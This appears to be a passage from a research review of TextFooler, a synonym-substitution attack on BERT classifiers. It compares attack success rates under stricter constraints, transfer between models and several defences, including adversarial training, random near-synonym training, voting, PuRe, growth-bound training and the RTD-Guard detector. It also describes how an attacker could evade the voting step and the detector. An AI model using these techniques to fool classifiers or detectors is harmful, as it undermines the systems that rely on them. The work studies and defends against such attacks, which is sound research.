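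The two similarity checks don't make up for this. Word similarity separates true synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, but is only slightly better than chance at separating true synonyms from synonyms in the wrong sense. The sentence encoder doesn't reliably separate even synonyms from antonyms, since replacing words with their opposites lowered its score about as much as replacing them with synonyms.

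### What stricter rules do to the attack

Morris and colleagues built TFAdjusted, a stricter version of TextFooler with thresholds based on human ratings. They raised the word-similarity threshold to 0.9 after asking people whether swapping one word for another preserves meaning. They then had people rate texts made at five sentence-similarity thresholds and chose 0.98, where the judges agreed on average that the meaning survived. They measured sentence similarity with a different encoder from TextFooler's, so the two sentence thresholds are not directly comparable. They also rejected any change that added an error detected by the grammar checker.

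| Dataset | TextFooler's success against BERT (%) | TFAdjusted (%) | TFAdjusted without the sentence check (%) | TFAdjusted without the word threshold (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB | 85.0 | 13.9 | 45.0 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 93.2 | 5.3 | 22.9 | 74.6 |
| MR | 86.6 | 10.6 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 | 31.2 | 69.8 |
| MultiNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 | 44.4 | 82.7 |

The word threshold accounts for most of the drop in TextFooler's success rate, which suggests that the attack relied heavily on loose synonyms. The texts made under the stricter rules also did better with human readers, who gave them average ratings for meaning between 3.94 and 4.18 and could tell altered MR sentences from real ones only 58.8% of the time. A poor search doesn't explain the low success rate on MR, since the much slower genetic search reached only 12.0% under the same rules.

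Hauser and colleagues made TextFooler's sentence check compare each new version with the original text instead of the previous version. This was a smaller change, but it had a surprisingly large effect. They then also tried higher thresholds. All the figures below are for a normally trained BERT, without the defence they also designed.

| Word threshold | Sentence threshold | Compared with | Success on AG News (%) | Success on Yelp (%) |
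| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | none | nothing | 88.8 | 91.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | previous version | 85.0 | 90.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | original | 25.0 | 49.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | original | 22.5 | 42.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | original | 11.6 | 25.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | original | 7.5 | 11.1 |

The sentence check in its usual form hardly restrains TextFooler. The disputed word threshold seems to matter little, since raising it from 0.5 to the paper's 0.7, with a slightly looser sentence threshold, lowered the attack's success rate by only 2.5 points on AG News and 6.6 on Yelp. The choice of text for the comparison matters far more.

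None of these stricter figures is the true rate of fair attacks. The encoder's score falls with almost every replaced word, so comparing with the original partly limits how many words TextFooler can change. It also blocks some texts that would have kept their label. Hauser and colleagues also object that the thresholds in TFAdjusted reject many replacements that people accept. One likely case is a negative review that calls a film "passable". When TextFooler changed this to "presentable", BERT went from 99.1% confidence in the negative label to 86.6% in the positive one, but TFAdjusted found no way to fool BERT on that review.

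Other evidence suggests that even TFAdjusted is too lenient. Chiang and Lee noticed that many of its successful attacks changed a verb to an ungrammatical form. To test the grammar checker, they put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 correct news items, and the checker found an average of 0.97 errors per item. TFAdjusted's reported 0% rate of new grammar errors therefore means only that this checker found none.

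Some of the remaining successes are still clear errors by BERT. One MR sentence advises people to "skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". TFAdjusted changed "film" to "films", and BERT's prediction switched from negative to positive. The change involves no loose synonym and leaves the advice to skip what is on screen just as clear. BERT's answer can depend on a detail that no reader would use to judge the review, even if such failures are much rarer than TextFooler's original success rates suggest.

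## Whether the examples fool other models and help in training

An attacker who can't send a service hundreds of queries per text could run TextFooler on their own model and submit the resulting examples to the service. This works only if the examples transfer, meaning a text altered to fool one model also fools another. Jin and colleagues tested transfer on IMDB and SNLI by collecting the altered texts that had fooled each model and measuring how accurately the other two models labelled them.

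| IMDB examples built to fool | WordCNN's accuracy (%) | WordLSTM's accuracy (%) | BERT's accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WordCNN | – | 84.9 | 90.2 |
| WordLSTM | 74.9 | – | 87.9 |
| BERT | 84.1 | 85.1 | – |

| SNLI examples built to fool | InferSent's accuracy (%) | ESIM's accuracy (%) | BERT's accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InferSent | – | 62.7 | 67.7 |
| ESIM | 49.4 | – | 59.3 |
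| BERT | 58.2 | 54.6 | – |

Every text in the WordLSTM row had fooled WordLSTM, but WordCNN labelled 74.9% of them correctly and BERT 87.9%. Lower accuracy means stronger transfer. BERT scored 90.9% on unaltered IMDB reviews, so the examples built to fool WordCNN hardly affected it. This comparison probably understates the effect a little, because TextFooler only attacks texts that the first model labelled correctly, and those are likely to be easier than average for the other models too.

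Transfer was much stronger on SNLI than on IMDB. The three models score between 84% and 89% on unaltered SNLI pairs. Jin and colleagues don't explain the difference, but length is a likely reason. An altered IMDB review still has about 200 unchanged words that a second model can use, while an eight-word SNLI hypothesis has few. Some of the second model's apparent errors may also be correct answers, because replacing words in entailment pairs sometimes changes the correct label.

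### Which examples transfer best

Jin and colleagues write that examples built against the most accurate model, BERT, transfer best, but the results in their table mostly contradict this. On IMDB, the other two models' average accuracy was 81.4% on examples built against WordLSTM and 84.6% on those built against BERT. On SNLI, the averages were about 54% for ESIM's examples and 56% for BERT's.

These averages cover different pairs of models, so it is fairer to compare two sets of examples on the same model. In four such comparisons, one of the sets was built against BERT. That set fooled ESIM more often than the other set did, but it fooled WordCNN and InferSent clearly less often. The two sets fooled WordLSTM about equally often.

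Xu and colleagues tested transfer in the other direction, from older models to BERT. They used the three best of their six attacks to build examples against two LSTM classifiers and a convolutional one, then tested those examples on BERT. TextFooler's examples fooled BERT least often. Xu and colleagues read through them and noticed that the original model's scores for the two labels were usually very close. TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, so its examples end up just past the point where the attacked model's prediction changes, and that point differs from model to model.

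TYC, the attack that transferred best in this test, also produced less fluent texts that kept less of the original content. Some of its advantage may therefore come from damaging the text more, which would lower any model's accuracy.

### Retraining on TextFooler's examples

To test adversarial training, Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on the MR and SNLI training sets, added the examples that fooled BERT to the training data with their original labels, and trained BERT again. The retrained model's accuracy under attack was 18.7% on MR, up from 11.5%, and 8.3% on SNLI, up from 4.0%. TextFooler also had to replace a larger share of the words, 21.0% instead of 16.7% on MR and 20.1% instead of 18.5% on SNLI.

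Jin and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and did not report how accurately the retrained models labelled unaltered text. If BERT still scored 86.0% on unaltered MR sentences after retraining, the share of correctly labelled sentences on which TextFooler could fool it fell from 86.6% to 78.3%.

Morris and colleagues repeated the MR experiment and found no significant change in robustness. They ran TextFooler on the 9,595 training sentences, which produced 7,382 adversarial examples, and trained BERT on the enlarged set five times with different random seeds. They did the same with 825 examples from TFAdjusted, their stricter attack, and again found no significant change. Robustness varied a lot between seeds, and even between passes through the data in a single run. Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model on each training set and happened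 to get a more robust one from the enlarged set.

In this test, training on TextFooler's examples also slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered sentences, while training on the 825 stricter examples slightly raised it. One possible reason is that some of TextFooler's replacements change the correct label, so training on the old label teaches BERT a wrong answer.

Hauser and colleagues retrained on a much larger scale, with 103,026 TextFooler examples for AG News and 179,335 for Yelp. They compared this with two other methods. One uses a different, faster attack to create new examples throughout training. The other, which they developed themselves, replaces words with random near-synonyms without running an attack.

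| Training method | AG News accuracy, unaltered (%) | TextFooler's success on AG News (%) | Yelp accuracy, unaltered (%) | TextFooler's success on Yelp (%) | Hours of training, AG News / Yelp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.6 | 85.0 | 97.3 | 90.5 | 0.3 / 0.5 |
| With TextFooler examples | 94.3 | 56.2 | 96.7 | 95.1 | 45 / 57 |
| With new examples throughout | 92.8 | 34.5 | 95.9 | 59.5 | 160 / 108 |
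| With random near-synonyms | 94.8 | 52.4 | 97.1 | 29.8 | 5.6 / 9.1 |

Retraining on TextFooler's examples helped considerably on AG News and not at all on Yelp. Hauser and colleagues suspect that Yelp reviews are so easy to attack that the examples are of little use for training. On Yelp, 26% of the examples differed from the original by only one or two words, compared with 11% on AG News. The table gives one figure per trained model, so the warning about lucky runs applies here too. Chance could easily explain the small rise on Yelp, but is less likely to explain the fall of nearly 29 points on AG News.

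Training on more adversarial examples per text helps only up to a point. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained BERT with up to four adversarial versions of each training sentence in SST-2. Its average resistance to three attacks, including TextFooler, improved, then levelled off at around three or four versions.

### Rare words as a cause

The success of random near-synonyms on Yelp is surprising because this method doesn't expose BERT to finished attacks. Hauser and colleagues found a likely reason when they counted how often words appeared in the fine-tuning data. On AG News, the words that TextFooler replaced appeared a median of 736 times, and their replacements appeared 18 times. On Yelp, the medians were 4,240 and 19. The rarer words may have appeared in BERT's pre-training data, but BERT had little chance during fine-tuning to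 learn what they indicate about a news topic or a customer's opinion.

They also checked which class each word was most typical of. On AG News, 67.3% of the replaced words were relatively most common in texts of the correct class, compared with only 24.6% of the replacements. Chance would be about 25%, because the task has four classes. The replacements therefore seem to work mainly by removing evidence for the correct topic, and much less by adding evidence for a particular wrong one.

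The counts alone can't prove that rarity causes the errors. Most words in any vocabulary are rare, so a common word's neighbours will usually be rare whether or not rarity helps the attack. BERT-Attack also fooled BERT on most AG News items using replacements with a median of 344 occurrences, though its rules are looser.

The training method is a more direct test of the idea. For each batch of texts, it picks out up to 40% of the words, choosing those that most affect the model's output and skipping stop words. It replaces each with a random word whose similarity to the original is above 0.5, then trains BERT on both versions. Less similar words are more likely to be chosen, because attacks favour them too. If w is the original word and v a candidate, the probability of choosing v is:

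p(v) = (1 − cos(w, v)) / (the sum of 1 − cos(w, u) over all candidates u)

Suppose a word has three candidates, with similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. Their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, so the method picks them with probabilities of 12.5%, 37.5% and 50%.

Training BERT with random near-synonyms cut TextFooler's success on Yelp by two thirds, which suggests that much of BERT's weakness there came from unfamiliar words rather than an inability to follow a reworded review. Unfamiliar words don't fully explain the weakness, since TextFooler still succeeded on more than half of AG News items. The comparison with training on TextFooler's own examples is also uneven, because BERT went through the data 12 times with the random near-synonyms and only twice with the TextFooler examples.

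### Voting over reworded copies

Hauser and colleagues then added a voting step that runs when the model classifies a text. The program makes eight copies of the text and replaces a random 40% of the words in each, apart from stop words, with random near-synonyms. BERT scores all eight copies, and the program picks the label with the highest total score.

With both steps, TextFooler's success rate was 3.9% on AG News and 4.4% on Yelp. Accuracy on unaltered text fell by less than a percentage point, to 93.8% and 96.6%. The vote depends on the earlier training, because a normally trained BERT performs poorly on text with so many random replacements. Without that training, accuracy on unaltered AG News items dropped to 87.9%.

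The vote probably works for the same reason that TextFooler's examples transfer poorly to other models. An altered text that only just crosses the boundary between two labels often returns to its original label when a few more words change.

These low success rates have a serious limitation. Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler against the retrained model without the vote, then applied the vote to the finished examples, whereas a real attacker would query the whole system. They expect that attack to be difficult because the random copies make it harder to find the words that matter. But an attacker could also keep replacing words after the first flip until the wrong label wins by a safe margin.

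Their results without the vote are more reliable, because in those tests the attack targeted the defended model. When they also made TextFooler compare each new version with the original text, retraining cut the attack's success rate from 25.0% to 16.1% on AG News and from 49.2% to 13.7% on Yelp.

### Changing how BERT represents a text

Some recent defences need no altered texts at all. Wang and colleagues designed one called PuRe, which changes the vectors that BERT produces for the words and word pieces of a text. In BERT, these vectors tend to share one dominant direction. PuRe finds that direction separately for each text and subtracts it before the classifier sees the vectors. If X is the table of vectors, with one row per word piece, and v is the dominant direction, written as a column of length 1, the new table is:

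X − (Xv)vᵀ

If a text has only two vectors, (4, 1) and (4, −1), the dominant direction is (1, 0), and removing each vector's component in that direction leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). Vectors that pointed in similar directions now point in opposite ones. Wang and colleagues hypothesised that spreading the vectors more evenly leaves fewer weak spots for an attack to exploit. They fine-tuned BERT in the usual way with this step built in, and tested it on six complete test sets.

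| Dataset | Accuracy on unaltered text, ordinary BERT → PuRe (%) | Accuracy under TextFooler, ordinary BERT → PuRe (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MR | 85.6 → 85.6 | 5.4 → 25.9 |
| SST-2, film reviews | 92.1 → 90.9 | 6.3 → 30.4 |
| CR, customer reviews | 92.3 → 88.8 | 4.0 → 37.2 |
| SUBJ, subjective or objective sentences | 97.4 → 96.8 | 25.3 → 67.9 |
| SICK, entailment | 86.9 → 84.3 | 20.8 → 38.7 |
| MRPC, paraphrases | 84.4 → 82.2 | 2.3 → 17.2 |

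The gains on MR are larger than those of nine earlier defences, which left accuracy under attack between 3.5% and 15.4%. TextFooler still fooled the defended model on 70% of the MR sentences that the model had labelled correctly.

PuRe also did much less for Qwen2.5, a newer model that generates text. On SST-2, it raised accuracy under TextFooler only from 5.7% to 9.1%. Removing the three strongest directions raised it to 13.2%. Removing five added almost nothing more and cut accuracy on unaltered text from 93.5% to 87.6%. Wang and colleagues think the useful information and the weaknesses in such models are spread over more directions.

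### Limiting how far the output can move

A defence can also come with a mathematical guarantee. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, calculate an upper limit on how strongly each number in the input can affect each number in the output. They call the table of these limits a growth bound matrix. If M_ij is the limit for input j and output i, and a replacement word shifts input j by δ_j, then output i can change by at most the sum of M_ij × |δ_j| over all inputs.

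With limits of 0.2 and 0.5 and shifts of 0.3 and 0.1, for example, the output can move by at most 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11. If the correct label leads by more than any permitted replacement could overcome, no search method can flip it. Training adds the sum of all the limits to the loss, so the model learns to react less to small changes.

On 500 IMDB reviews, TextFooler cut undefended BERT's accuracy from 92.1% to 10.3%. The defended model scored 92.1% before the attack and 90.6% after it, so the defence did not reduce ordinary accuracy. This is the best result against TextFooler among these defences, but Bouri and Saoud measured the 90.6% under one attack and did not prove that this share of reviews was safe. The defended system used BERT to supply word vectors to an LSTM. Their formulas cover the LSTM but not BERT, so the guarantee presumably doesn't extend all the way from the words to the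 label. With S4, a different kind of model, the same method gave only 52.6% accuracy under TextFooler.

A follow-up by Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), *S-GBT*, also limits how quickly the model's sensitivity can change, which matters when a replacement shifts the input a long way. They tested it on convolutional and LSTM models against three other attacks, but not against TextFooler. This time the convolutional model's accuracy on unaltered text fell sharply, from 89.7% to 79.4% on IMDB and from 72.6% to 63.3% on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions sorted by topic.

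The reported gains should also be treated with caution. On Yahoo! Answers, the new model kept 88.6% accuracy under one attack, compared with 66.2% for the earlier method. The 88.6% covers only texts that the model labelled correctly before the attack, so its accuracy across all texts was about 56%. The 66.2% appears to cover all texts, so the older method may be the better one.

### Detecting the altered texts

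A detector tries to catch altered texts without changing the model. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use ELECTRA, a language model pre-trained to spot words that another model had swapped in. ELECTRA picks the five word pieces that look most like replacements, and the detector hides them and compares the target model's confidence in its chosen label before and after. A large change suggests an attack, because an ordinary text usually keeps its label when a few odd-looking words are hidden.

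In one AG News item, TextFooler changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and BERT's label changed from science and technology to world affairs, with a confidence of 0.54. When the suspicious words were hidden, the label changed back to science and technology with a confidence of 0.96, so BERT's confidence in world affairs fell by at least 0.50. The detector squares this change, which gives at least 0.25, and by default raises an alarm above 0.09.

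At a setting that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary texts, RTD-Guard caught 97.5% of TextFooler's examples on AG News, 98.5% on IMDB and 99.1% on Yelp. It caught 96.3% of TFAdjusted's examples on IMDB and all of them on AG News and Yelp. Checking a text took about four times as long as classifying it with BERT alone.

BERT's own accuracy doesn't change, but the detector's false alarms are a separate problem. If one text in a hundred is an attack, then 10,000 texts include 100 attacks. The detector would catch about 98 of them but also flag 990 ordinary texts, so roughly nine in ten alarms would be false.

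Zhu and colleagues tested the detector on ready-made examples from attacks on an undefended BERT. An attacker who knew about the detector could also run ELECTRA and choose only replacements that it rates as natural.
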